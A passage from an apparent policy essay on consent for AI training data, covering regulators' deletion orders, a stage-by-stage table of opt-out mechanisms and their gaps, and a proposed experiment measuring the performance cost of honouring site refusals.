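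Such an order is easier to check than unlearning, and it takes away what the company gained, whereas a fine alone may cost the company less than the model earns. The settlement between Anthropic and the authors covered the pirated files but not any model.

The FTC acted in these cases because companies had misled their users or broken a specific law on children's data. A company that scraped the designer's résumé never promised her anything, so she would have a much weaker case. None of these orders involved a general-purpose language model, and a regulator might hesitate to destroy one over a small part of its data when millions of people use it. If the developer has published the parameters, deleting its own copy would achieve little.

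### A pipeline that carries permission to the model

Someone who wanted permission to follow a work from its source to a finished model would find many of the parts already available.

| Stage | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Posting | Preferences for a whole site, and a draft standard for single files | A choice for each author, and any way for people like the designer's manager to object |
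| Collecting | Archives that keep the page address and date | Image collections that always do the same |
| Preparing | Retroactive opt-outs, removal of contact details, tools that find near-duplicates | Use of those tools to extend a refusal to copies on other sites |
| Training | Methods that reduce memorization, separate modules for large contributors | Modules small enough for individuals |
| Withdrawal | Exclusion from the next model, output filters, removal of a module | Proof that a method has removed the influence of particular data |
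| Reuse | Public lists of training data for a few open models | Records that follow data into models trained on another model's output |

Even the first stage is unreliable because platforms choose many of the settings, as *Who sets the consent signal?* found. The last gap may be the hardest to close. When developers train on text that another model wrote, nobody can trace the people whose work made that text possible, as *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) points out.

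Developers could start applying a site's refusal to copies of its pages now. They already search for near-identical documents because repetition makes models worse. If one copy came from a site that refused, they could remove all the others too. They would sometimes remove a page whose owner was happy to share it, so they would need a way to correct such mistakes.

To find out how much worse models perform without the data, a large developer would have to train matched models at several sizes, perhaps 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, on different versions of one collection. One version would contain everything. A second would leave out the sites that refuse, and a third would also leave out all copies of their pages. A fourth would keep only openly licensed text. A fifth would keep a random tenth of the pages, as if one author in ten had opted in, though real volunteers would differ from a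 random sample. Every model would get the same amount of computing and the same later training as an assistant. The tests should include medicine, everyday situations, dialects and less common languages, where the losses are likely to be greatest.

If the performance gap between models trained with and without the refused text stayed close to zero as the models grew, developers could no longer call it impracticable to obey refusals. If the gap widened, an ethics board could weigh a measured loss instead of a developer's guess, and the developer would know roughly how much the missing text was worth.
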